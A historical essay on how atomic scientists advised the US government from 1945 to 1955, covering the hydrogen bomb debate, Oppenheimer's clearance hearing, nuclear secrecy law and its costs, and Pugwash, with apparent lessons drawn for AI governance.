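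The public could not read the Franck Report until 1946, and then only after the bomb project's censors had cut it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report*, found that several of the cuts protected no technical secret. He deciphered one heavily crossed-out sentence, though he was not quite certain of one word. It expressed the fear that early use of the bomb without warning "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany".

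### "No claim to special competence"

Five days after Franck's group finished, four senior physicists gave the government the opposite advice. Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, made up the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists were "not unanimous". Some wanted a demonstration, while others wanted to save American lives by using the bomb at once. The panel was closer to the second view and wrote that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

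They then added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. This was true, but they had just offered an opinion on one of those problems. As physicists, they could say how bright an explosion on an island would look, but neither they nor Franck's group had special knowledge of whether it would persuade the Japanese government to surrender. Physics also couldn't settle how many American lives to risk for a better chance of a treaty, a kind of question Dahl thought experts had no special ability to answer.

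The panel also advised the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and to ask for their suggestions. When President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July, he avoided telling him clearly about the project. Officials thus followed the panel's advice only where it agreed with their plans. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin dated the first major split among the scientists to the hydrogen bomb debate of 1949. But they had clearly disagreed on a major question in June 1945, and when eminent advisers disagree, a government can choose the advice it prefers.

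### International control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and people listened. In late 1945 some thirty of them went to Washington to lobby for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States and for international control. The fullest account of the campaign for international control is *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which examines it for lessons about governing AI.

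In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The committee gave the problem to a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer. Most of the people involved knew little or nothing about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them the physics and then did much of the drafting, with unusual freedom for an adviser.

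The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal Report, finished in March, started from the view that inspection alone would not work. If countries could run their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was for. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own every mine and operate every dangerous plant. Any national mine would then be a violation in itself, and easy to recognise. The Authority would do its own research, including on weapons, and spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would get them all if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

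Countries could still build power stations that used fuel the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope, which would spoil the fuel for bombs but not for electricity. The report admitted that a determined country could undo the mixing with a large effort. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and it has never worked as hoped. The weakest part of the plan was therefore a technical claim, the kind that Oppenheimer's colleagues on the committee were least able to check.

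Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present a plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and obtained the power to change it. The scientists were unhappy about the appointment but had no effective response. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own.

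| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority owns them all | Private firms may run them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Response to cheating | Early warning, and plants spread among countries | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country's own courts, with the Security Council veto intact |
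| First step | Set up the Authority | Survey Soviet resources | Ban the bomb |
| American bombs | Handover in stages, with their final fate left vague | The United States gives up little in the early stages | Destruction within three months |

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch wanted information about both before the United States gave anything up. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could take the information and then abandon the process. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a similar conclusion from another recent study, that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

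The quarrel over the Security Council veto, which took up much of the negotiation, probably mattered less. If a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Council had voted.

The original plan would very likely have failed too. Any system open enough to reassure the Americans would have given them a detailed view of Soviet territory, which Soviet leaders considered a danger in itself. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. On the American side, many officials thought their monopoly would last for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The scientists' estimates were much better than his, but his access to secret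 information made him hard to contradict.

The commission voted in December 1946, with ten countries in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined" and that preventing it would have taken something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, rather than better policymaking. They warn that they may be too confident in this, because historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Still, the scientists seem to have been right about the arms race and to have had no workable way of stopping it.

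### The advice of October 1949

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission a General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, a small group began pressing for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The group included Edward Teller, Lawrence, commissioner Lewis Strauss, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

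The Super would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, whose nuclei would fuse and release energy. Deuterium was cheap, and designers could keep adding more, so the only limit on the bomb's power was what a plane or ship could carry.

Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949. They reported that an "imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to suit his moral views, but this estimate is good evidence that he did not. The committee supported other work on nuclear weapons, and recommended studying how to produce more fissionable material, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on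 fission bombs boosted by a little fusion. But all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, and they wanted the government to declassify enough about it to explain to the public a decision not to pursue it.

The members of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about whether the refusal to build the hydrogen bomb, or Super, should depend on the Soviet Union. James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote the majority's statement, and Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith, Lee DuBridge, Oliver Buckley and Oppenheimer signed it with him. They argued that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. If the Soviet Union used one, they argued, the large American stock of fission bombs would be enough for reprisals. They thought the United States could set an example by holding back and put some limit on "the totality of war".

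Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language, calling the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made a weaker commitment, proposing that the President invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could finish a hydrogen bomb without testing it and other countries would probably detect the test.

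The absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of the country putting great effort into the weapon but could not conclude that it should not do so.

In *In Any Light*, Galison and Bernstein (1989) traced the committee members' views through the archives and found that Oppenheimer and Fermi had supported the Super during the war, turned against it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947, and turned against it once more in October 1949. Oppenheimer later said that Conant's firmness had influenced him. Galison and Bernstein also found gaps in the committee's advice, which its members had written in a weekend. The members did not explain why slow work on the bomb had been acceptable for more than two years but was now wrong. Nor did the two factions fully debate whether a Soviet Super would make an American one necessary, as Fermi and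 Rabi implied, or whether fission bombs would be enough, as the majority thought.

In December, DuBridge compared the cost of destroying a given area with a Super and with fission bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a Super with 1,000 times the energy of a fission bomb would destroy 1,000^(2/3), or 100, times the area. Few targets were that large, and he thought thirty fission bombs could do the same job on any realistic one. Each Super would use the fissionable material of about four fission bombs. Making its tritium, a form of hydrogen needed for ignition, would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. Building a Super would therefore mean giving up about eight fission bombs. After allowing for other expenses, DuBridge reckoned that a Super would be only two or three times cheaper than fission bombs for the area destroyed.

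McMahon used the same kind of comparison against the committee. He asked what the moral difference was between one Super that could burn 1,000 square miles and 143 fission bombs that could burn the same area. He pointed out that the conventional raids on Hamburg and Tokyo had each killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. DuBridge answered that people could think the Super would make matters worse without calling the fission bomb moral.

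### Seven minutes in January

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against developing the weapon. Lilienthal (1949) sent the commissioners' views to Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. Lilienthal, by then chairman, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposed the weapon. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control, and to go ahead with the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean argued that public renunciation could give Moscow a monopoly and would have "no good effect on the Kremlin". Smyth wrote that eight years of thinking about such questions had made him "keenly aware of my lack of special competence in this field", which is close to what the Scientific Panel had written in 1945. He also recommended an early review of the decision if new negotiations failed.

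The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. Acheson's opinion probably mattered more than any other official's. He was by then Secretary of State, and he had worked closely with Oppenheimer in 1946 and liked him. After hearing Oppenheimer out, Acheson asked a colleague how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". On 31 January 1950 Acheson, the Secretary of Defense and Lilienthal, who had signed reluctantly, gave Truman their recommendation to go ahead. The White House meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman announced his approval that day.

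Truman had forbidden government scientists to discuss the hydrogen bomb in public, and he kept the subject secret after deciding to pursue it. Conant and several others believed that secrecy had cost them the argument. A poll taken that week only partly supports this view. It found that 73% of Americans favoured building the bomb and 18% did not, but about half preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed. They held this preference without the facts that the General Advisory Committee had asked the government to release.

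The scientists' defeat was respectable in terms of accountability, because they answered to a commission that answered to an elected president, and he rejected their advice. Several of them then helped to build the weapon. Fermi went to Los Alamos in the summer of 1950 and worked on calculations that showed Teller's existing design would probably fail. Hans Bethe, who had opposed the Super from outside the committee, joined the work after the Korean War began, hoping at first that the bomb would prove impossible. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. He later described the new programme as "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The scientists' willingness to help can be seen as respect for an elected government's decision, but Oppenheimer's phrase suggests that his moral objection had depended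 more on the technical doubts than the majority's statement implied.

### What waiting would have cost

The physicist Herbert York was the first director of Livermore, the weapons laboratory that Teller had campaigned for, so he had no obvious reason to side with Oppenheimer. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he considered what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored his restraint.

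In November 1952 the United States tested Mike, a ten-megaton device (equal to ten million tons of TNT), and a very large fission bomb of half a megaton. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of a few hundred kilotons that got part of its energy from fusion. This was not a true superbomb, because the design could not be scaled up indefinitely. The Soviet Union first tested a design without that limit in November 1955.

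York assumed that without a programme for the Super the United States would still have tested its large fission bomb, so the Soviet test of August 1953 would have brought Moscow level but not ahead. American laboratories would have detected the fusion in the fallout, and the United States would have begun a crash programme. The Mike test came 33 months after Truman's decision. Roughly the same interval from August 1953 would have put an equivalent American test in the spring of 1956, though York thought that better computers and the work on boosted bombs might have saved a few months.

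| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| Most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the Soviet Union would have been ahead by a few months. That lead would have mattered little, because turning a first test into a usable arsenal takes years and the United States had more factories. In the case York thought most probable, the United States would have stayed ahead, because Soviet designers would have had neither the news that a much bigger bomb was possible nor any clues from Mike's fallout.

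Some of this is open to doubt. Teller considered a 1951 test essential to his confidence in going further, but York's alternative world leaves out the programme that included it. York relied on the separate test of a boosted bomb to make up for it. Yuli Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, later denied that his scientists had learned anything useful from Mike's fallout, which makes a long Soviet delay somewhat less likely. York also knew things that Truman did not. In January 1950 Strauss could suggest that the Soviet Union was already ahead, and nobody could prove him wrong.

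Most of these objections do not affect York's worst case, because it already assumes the actual Soviet date. Another year's delay in the American programme would have been uncomfortable, but the United States would still have had a large stock of fission bombs and the half-megaton weapon. The majority had argued in 1949 that fission bombs would be enough for reprisals, so York's reconstruction supports their reasoning as well as their conclusion.

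Teller's side has a stronger case on what restraint could have achieved. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that they could only delay it by some years. The evidence on the Soviet programme mostly supports him. Soviet physicists had studied the weapon seriously for some years before 1950, and their government gave it high priority at about the same time as Truman did. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. York himself thought a delay had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement, perhaps between Eisenhower and Khrushchev, but he believed so large a benefit justified a small risk. On this evidence, following the committee's advice would probably have done the United States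 little harm and achieved little.

### Did the scientists lose because they lacked power?

In their report *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from these years that expertise, prestige, good arguments and access to powerful people are not enough to influence decisions reliably. They argue that "to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker" (quoted in Langosco 2022, *Linkpost*).

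Their best example is probably Niels Bohr. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before an arms race began. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but a month later he and Churchill secretly resolved to keep the project hidden and put Bohr under surveillance. In 1945 Szilard failed to persuade Oppenheimer that the United States should not bomb Japanese cities, and his petition to Truman probably never arrived.

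Teller and Lawrence got the hydrogen bomb programme they wanted, although neither had a vote on the Atomic Energy Commission or a seat on its General Advisory Committee. They succeeded because McMahon, Strauss and the Joint Chiefs already leaned towards it. Lilienthal opposed the programme and lost, even though he chaired the commission that would build the bomb and sat on the three-man group that advised Truman. Similarly, the government largely accepted the advisory committee's advice to expand the fission programme but rejected its advice against developing the hydrogen bomb, although both came from the same people in the same report.

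International control is an even harder case for Burja and Lerangis. The plan needed Stalin's agreement, so no American could have decided it alone, not even Oppenheimer as president.

A reader who replied to Langosco similarly argued that Bohr and Szilard had far more influence than most scientists and failed because their task was very hard. The reader also mentioned luck. Szilard had just obtained his superior's support for sending Roosevelt a memorandum when the radio announced Roosevelt's death. Langosco accepts only a weaker version of the thesis, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with. This version fits the evidence better. The scientists had little idea how to respond when Truman appointed Baruch, and Rabi regretted that the committee's members had simply gone home after their October 1949 meeting while their opponents lobbied.

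The strong version would also be a worrying lesson for a vanguard to learn, because an adviser who concludes that only decision-makers matter has a reason to seek control. He then needs a much better answer when asked who gave him that control.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer's influence depended on a security clearance, which the government could withdraw. In November 1953 William Borden, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb as McMahon's chief of staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission, by then chaired by Strauss, suspended the clearance and drew up charges. Most concerned Oppenheimer's ties to communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which officials had known about for years. Others concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

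A three-man board heard the case in private in April and May 1954. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on his conversations with his lawyers. The other side also used secret evidence, much of which his lawyers could not see. Teller testified that he did not think Oppenheimer disloyal but would prefer to see the country's vital interests in "hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more", and many physicists never forgave him for saying so.

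The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Its majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the result by four votes to one in June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Smyth, who had voted against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was the only dissenter. The commission's majority based its opinion on Oppenheimer's associations and on defects in his character, and denied relying on his advice about the bomb. Galison and Bernstein nevertheless conclude that his opposition to the bomb counted against him, and other advisers could hardly have missed the connection.

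Oppenheimer never advised the government on secret matters again, although the Atomic Energy Commission gave him its Fermi Award in 1963. The Department of Energy later inherited the commission's records and powers. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision against him because the commission had broken its own rules in reaching it.

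## Nuclear secrecy as law, from 1946

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress made access to atomic secrets depend on an FBI report about a person's "character, associations, and loyalty". This rule later ended Oppenheimer's career as an adviser. In 1940, the physicists on Breit's committee had advised journals which papers to hold back, and an author who disagreed could publish elsewhere. The act gave that decision to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members were appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and a physicist who defied the commission risked prison.

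The standard history of this change is Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), which several scholars debate with him in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023). Elected officials now backed secrecy, but very few people had shaped it. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that about three people probably drafted and proofread the clause on Restricted Data, and that about seven wrote the guidelines for the whole classification system.

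### What Restricted Data means

The Act defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. It exempted only data that the commission had decided it could safely publish. Atomic information was therefore secret from the moment it existed, whoever had thought of it, whereas an ordinary government secret begins when an official classifies a document. Officials came to call atomic information "born classified". A physicist with no government job could create Restricted Data without knowing it, by working something out from library books.

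Disclosing such data was a crime if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe the data would be used that way. The maximum penalty was death, which required a jury's recommendation and proof of intent to injure the United States. The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons and required inventors to report their work to the commission. Szilard, who had used a patent to keep his idea secret, would have had to report it under the Act.

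Congress also banned exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. This shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Congress had made the penalties harsher because of the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946.

The same Act told the commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas". Lilienthal, its first chairman, took this seriously but made little progress, and the first report of his declassification committee was classified. The commission released much more under Lewis Strauss, the chairman who had helped to remove Oppenheimer, because President Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful nuclear power. Congress revised the law in 1954 to allow it. According to the historian Jonathan Hunt, a contributor to the roundtable, the commission released enough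 for sixteen volumes of papers at a Geneva conference in 1955 and thirty-three more at another in 1958.

### How long the monopoly lasted

Franck's group had estimated that other countries would catch up in three or four years, but the people who had built the factories expected it to take much longer. According to War on the Rocks, James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one that enriched American uranium, including five to develop its porous barriers. General Groves was even more confident, writing in 1948 that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it the "complete blueprints" on the day of victory over Japan.

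By the CIA's own account, the agency estimated in July 1948 that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, with mid-1953 the most probable date. It circulated the same projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

American secrecy did not prevent a Soviet bomb programme. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), citing a book by the historian Michael Gordin, reports that forecasters had underrated Soviet engineers and overlooked the uranium available in the Soviet Union and Germany. Rafferty's estimate was flawed because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium and so did not have to wait for an enrichment plant. Soviet secrecy also made the work hard to follow, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

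In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to passing the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at keeping information from the press, allied countries and legislators than at catching spies.

Fuchs mattered less than most people assumed. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's data to coordinate their research and check their own results, not as a blueprint. Gordin found that even where they had full American details, they had to measure the properties of Soviet materials afresh, down to the glue and solder. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, two historians in the roundtable, conclude from Wellerstein's book that spying sped up the Soviet bomb little, if at all. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet programme, thought that without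 spying the first test might have come in 1951 or 1952. Even on his estimate, perfect security would have extended the four-year American monopoly by only two or three years.

Much of the knowledge had never been secret. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, its official history of the project, which soon appeared in Russian. The physicist Henry Smyth had emphasised physics in it because the engineering was more sensitive, and this persuaded the public that "the secret" was a piece of physics. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes Groves's 1945 testimony that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off".

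Groves was right that factories mattered more than documents. But if complete blueprints would have saved the Soviet Union little time, it is hard to see why the law had to protect them with the death penalty.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Soon after the war, young physicists in Pennsylvania ran seminars on how the bomb worked, using prewar papers and Smyth's history. According to Physics Today, the point was that none of them was an expert on the subject. In 1964 the government tried something similar in secret.

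By then the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had the bomb, and officials worried about an unknown "Nth country" that might be next. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, wanted to know whether such a country could design a credible weapon without secret information. It gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates (National Security Archive, 2025). Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. None of them had access to classified information. The laboratory planned for one year, but the experiment ran from the spring of 1964 to the spring of 1967 and took about three person-years.

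The supervisors communicated with the team only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. The physicists needed "Q" clearances, required for weapons information, because any design they produced would be Restricted Data as soon as they thought of it.

Experts judged Dobson and Selden's design credible, and Dobson learned that a bomb built from it would have been roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The two men then toured government agencies, giving secret briefings in the style of a television news programme.

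This is strong evidence that secrecy could not contain the basic knowledge, although the volunteers were not typical. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. They could also use the laboratory's computers and did not have to make anything. The report estimated that a plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff. Frank thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints, because much of it comes from practice and from working with experienced colleagues.

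### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, set out to show that anyone who looked could find even the secret of the hydrogen bomb. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Morland interviewed weapons scientists, read encyclopedia articles, and arrived at an account of the design accurate enough to alarm the government. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to print it.

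The government went to court, and a federal judge stopped the magazine from publishing the article. He reasoned that wrongly stopping it would violate the magazine's freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to thermonuclear war. The vanguard argument relies on the same premise about irreversible harm.

The injunction lasted about six months. By asking for it, officials had signalled that Morland was broadly right, and his supporters went looking for the same information. A government lawyer conceded that "nobody could know, what was out there" (quoted in the roundtable). After a newspaper printed a letter with similar content, the government abandoned the case and the magazine published the article. No appeals court decided whether Congress may make a private citizen's own ideas secret from the moment they are conceived.

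Morland wanted to discredit secrecy rather than help anyone build a bomb, and there is no evidence that any country got one through his article. But he too had decided on everyone's behalf what was safe to publish. The officials he opposed tended to think that only they could judge what should stay secret. Wellerstein noticed that activists like Morland often accepted the need for some secrets but believed that "only they had the wisdom" to draw the line.

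### Why so few countries have the bomb

Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than informed people feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world of the 1970s might contain 15 or 20 nuclear powers. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to avert, and the efforts such warnings encouraged are part of the reason there are fewer nuclear powers.

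Secrecy probably deserves only a small part of the credit. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that a capable team could produce a basic design within a few years. Burr considers the most significant barrier to be access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. Governments can guard this material, count it and inspect the plants that make it. The 1946 Act gave the commission ownership of all such material in the United States, and that part of the law has held up better than its controls on information.

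Politics also reduced the number of countries that wanted a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world's governments promised not to acquire one and accepted inspections. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programs.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans calculates that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 definitively failed, and that most of the successful ones took far longer than expected. He blames rulers, who in several developing countries unintentionally obstructed their own projects by undermining the professionalism of their scientists and engineers. His cases include Iraq, Yugoslavia and Argentina. Hymans's explanation covers projects that governments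 started, so it does little to explain countries such as Japan that chose not to start one. It also doesn't rule out some role for secrecy, since a badly managed team may suffer most from missing information.

The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, is the best evidence that leaks can matter. In the 1970s he took designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges from a contractor in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them to build its bomb, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The stolen information was valuable because it helped a country make fissile material, the hardest step to do alone. But Libya, which bought equipment as well as documents, never came close to a weapon. Information seems to have helped most in countries that already had the engineers and organisation to use it.

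Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the written information a country had usually doesn't explain why it succeeded or failed in seeking the bomb. He also gave the best argument for secrecy, which is that it may make getting the bomb slower and more expensive and so leave more time for diplomacy. He thought this reasonable but hard to prove. After many years of research, he wrote about whether nuclear secrecy works: "I still don't know, and I am not sure I ever will".

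### What secrecy cost Americans

The harm at home is better documented. The commission began testing bombs in Nevada in 1951. It told makers of photographic film where to expect fallout, which could fog their products, but gave no comparable warning to families whose milk contained radioactive iodine. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the tests might eventually cause between 10,000 and 75,000 cases of thyroid cancer. Officials had some reason to guard the detailed chemistry of fallout, which can contain clues to a bomb's design, but this does not explain why parents could not know how much iodine was in the milk.

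In December 1949 the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine outside of any bomb test, partly to develop ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living nearby learned of it in 1986.

President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994, after journalists and the Department of Energy had publicized the subject. Its 1995 report identified about 4,000 experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most involved doses unlikely to cause physical harm, but researchers often failed to obtain consent. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it, and most or all of them did not know what they were receiving. A 1947 Atomic Energy Commission memorandum ordered staff to keep documents on human experiments secret if they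 might adversely affect public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The committee found that officials had hidden some of this work to avoid embarrassment and legal liability, reasons unrelated to keeping nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union.

Congress was supposed to notice such things through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had unusually good access to the commission. But secrecy limited what members could tell their colleagues or voters, and leaders such as McMahon were more interested in building more weapons than in restraint. Even documents for the President could be incomplete. In 1947 Lilienthal left the number of assembled bombs out of a document for Truman and told him the number from memory.

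The law professor Sudha Setty argues in the roundtable that Congress willingly gave up much of its power over security information. In 1955 it created a commission to examine the whole system. The commission's legislative proposals were to prosecute people who published secrets and to allow more evidence from wiretaps. Courts also deferred to the government. In a 1953 case brought by the widows of three civilians, the Supreme Court accepted the government's claim that an air force accident report contained military secrets, though no judge had read it. When the report became public in the 1990s, it contained evidence of negligence but no military secrets.

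### Secrecy and democratic control

The political scientist Sterre van Buuren argues that harms like these follow from how governments think about nuclear strategy. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, she sets a minimal test for democracy. Citizens must be able to control a policy by voting, organising or taking part directly, all of which require information. Nuclear secrecy fails this test partly because nobody can tell how much secrecy is enough to stop proliferation or preserve deterrence, so officials keep adding more. American governments understated the cost of their arsenal and hid accidents, and US nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, by which time the officials responsible are usually dead.

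Deterrence can also require secrecy about intentions. Suppose most citizens want their government to threaten nuclear retaliation but never carry it out. They cannot say so openly without weakening the threat, and a candidate who agrees with them has to sound willing to launch. Voters therefore cannot tell that candidate from one who would launch.

Van Buuren distinguishes these limits from others that no reform could remove. A handful of people could start and finish a nuclear war within hours, and the war might destroy the institutions that would hold them to account. By contrast, governments could loosen secrecy about strategy if they accepted that an arsenal deters attack merely by existing. She admits that voters might find this hard to accept with confidence.

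Nuclear secrecy has been worse elsewhere than in the United States. In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren notes that only the United States and France publish how many warheads they have, and that secrecy about French tests in Polynesia contributed to the radioactive poisoning of thousands of civilians.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that nobody sensible wants to publish launch codes or working designs. Van Buuren agrees that there is "a strong case for the necessity of nuclear secrecy", but asks that officials be able to discuss what kind of thing they are hiding and eventually release it. Wellerstein's account of the officials who decide what to keep secret raises a harder objection. Releasing any single fact usually brings little benefit and could at worst do enormous, permanent harm, so a careful official will keep it secret. Thousands of such decisions, each sensible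 on its own, produce a system so large that the public can no longer follow nuclear policy. Officials also cannot easily justify a particular secret to outsiders, because a full explanation would reveal it.

This defence is persuasive for designs and for the technology for producing fissile material. It does not cover budgets, accidents, radiation doses or experiments on patients. Citizens needed that information to judge the people acting for them, and without it they could hardly take back the power they had delegated. Dahl objected to guardianship on the same ground.

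Wellerstein thinks secrecy at first encouraged trust, because outsiders assumed that anything so closely guarded must be well run. In the 1970s, after Vietnam and Watergate, many Americans began to assume that officials were hiding corruption. In the 1990s the Department of Energy tried to repair the damage by having classification officials meet historians and people who lived near weapons plants or downwind of the tests. Wellerstein thought such meetings would at least make the officials' decisions seem less arbitrary. But he still finds that scholars decline to discuss the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons because they assume the important facts are secret, although many are public.

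## Pugwash and the test ban

By the mid-1950s, American scientists who wanted to change nuclear policy no longer had Oppenheimer, their best-placed colleague, in government, and secrecy law limited what the others could say. Some of them tried meeting Soviet scientists in private to argue about the arms race, which required neither an official post nor secret information. Participants could then take the ideas back to their own governments.

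The philosopher Bertrand Russell and ten scientists proposed such a meeting in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Russell read out in London that July. Einstein had signed it shortly before his death, and Joliot, who had refused to keep quiet about fission in 1939, signed it too. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and that the public and many people in authority had not understood this. They also claimed that experts' views on the question did not depend on politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". Teller was a counterexample, since he knew more about hydrogen bombs than any of them and was much less pessimistic.

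The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 contains the first two premises of a vanguard argument, that there is a grave danger and that one group sees it sooner, but its signatories did not ask for any control. They wanted governments to acknowledge that a world war could no longer serve their purposes, and to settle disputes peacefully. The manifesto offered a choice between renouncing war and putting an end to mankind. That choice has so far proved too stark, because nuclear powers have fought many wars since then without using the bomb.

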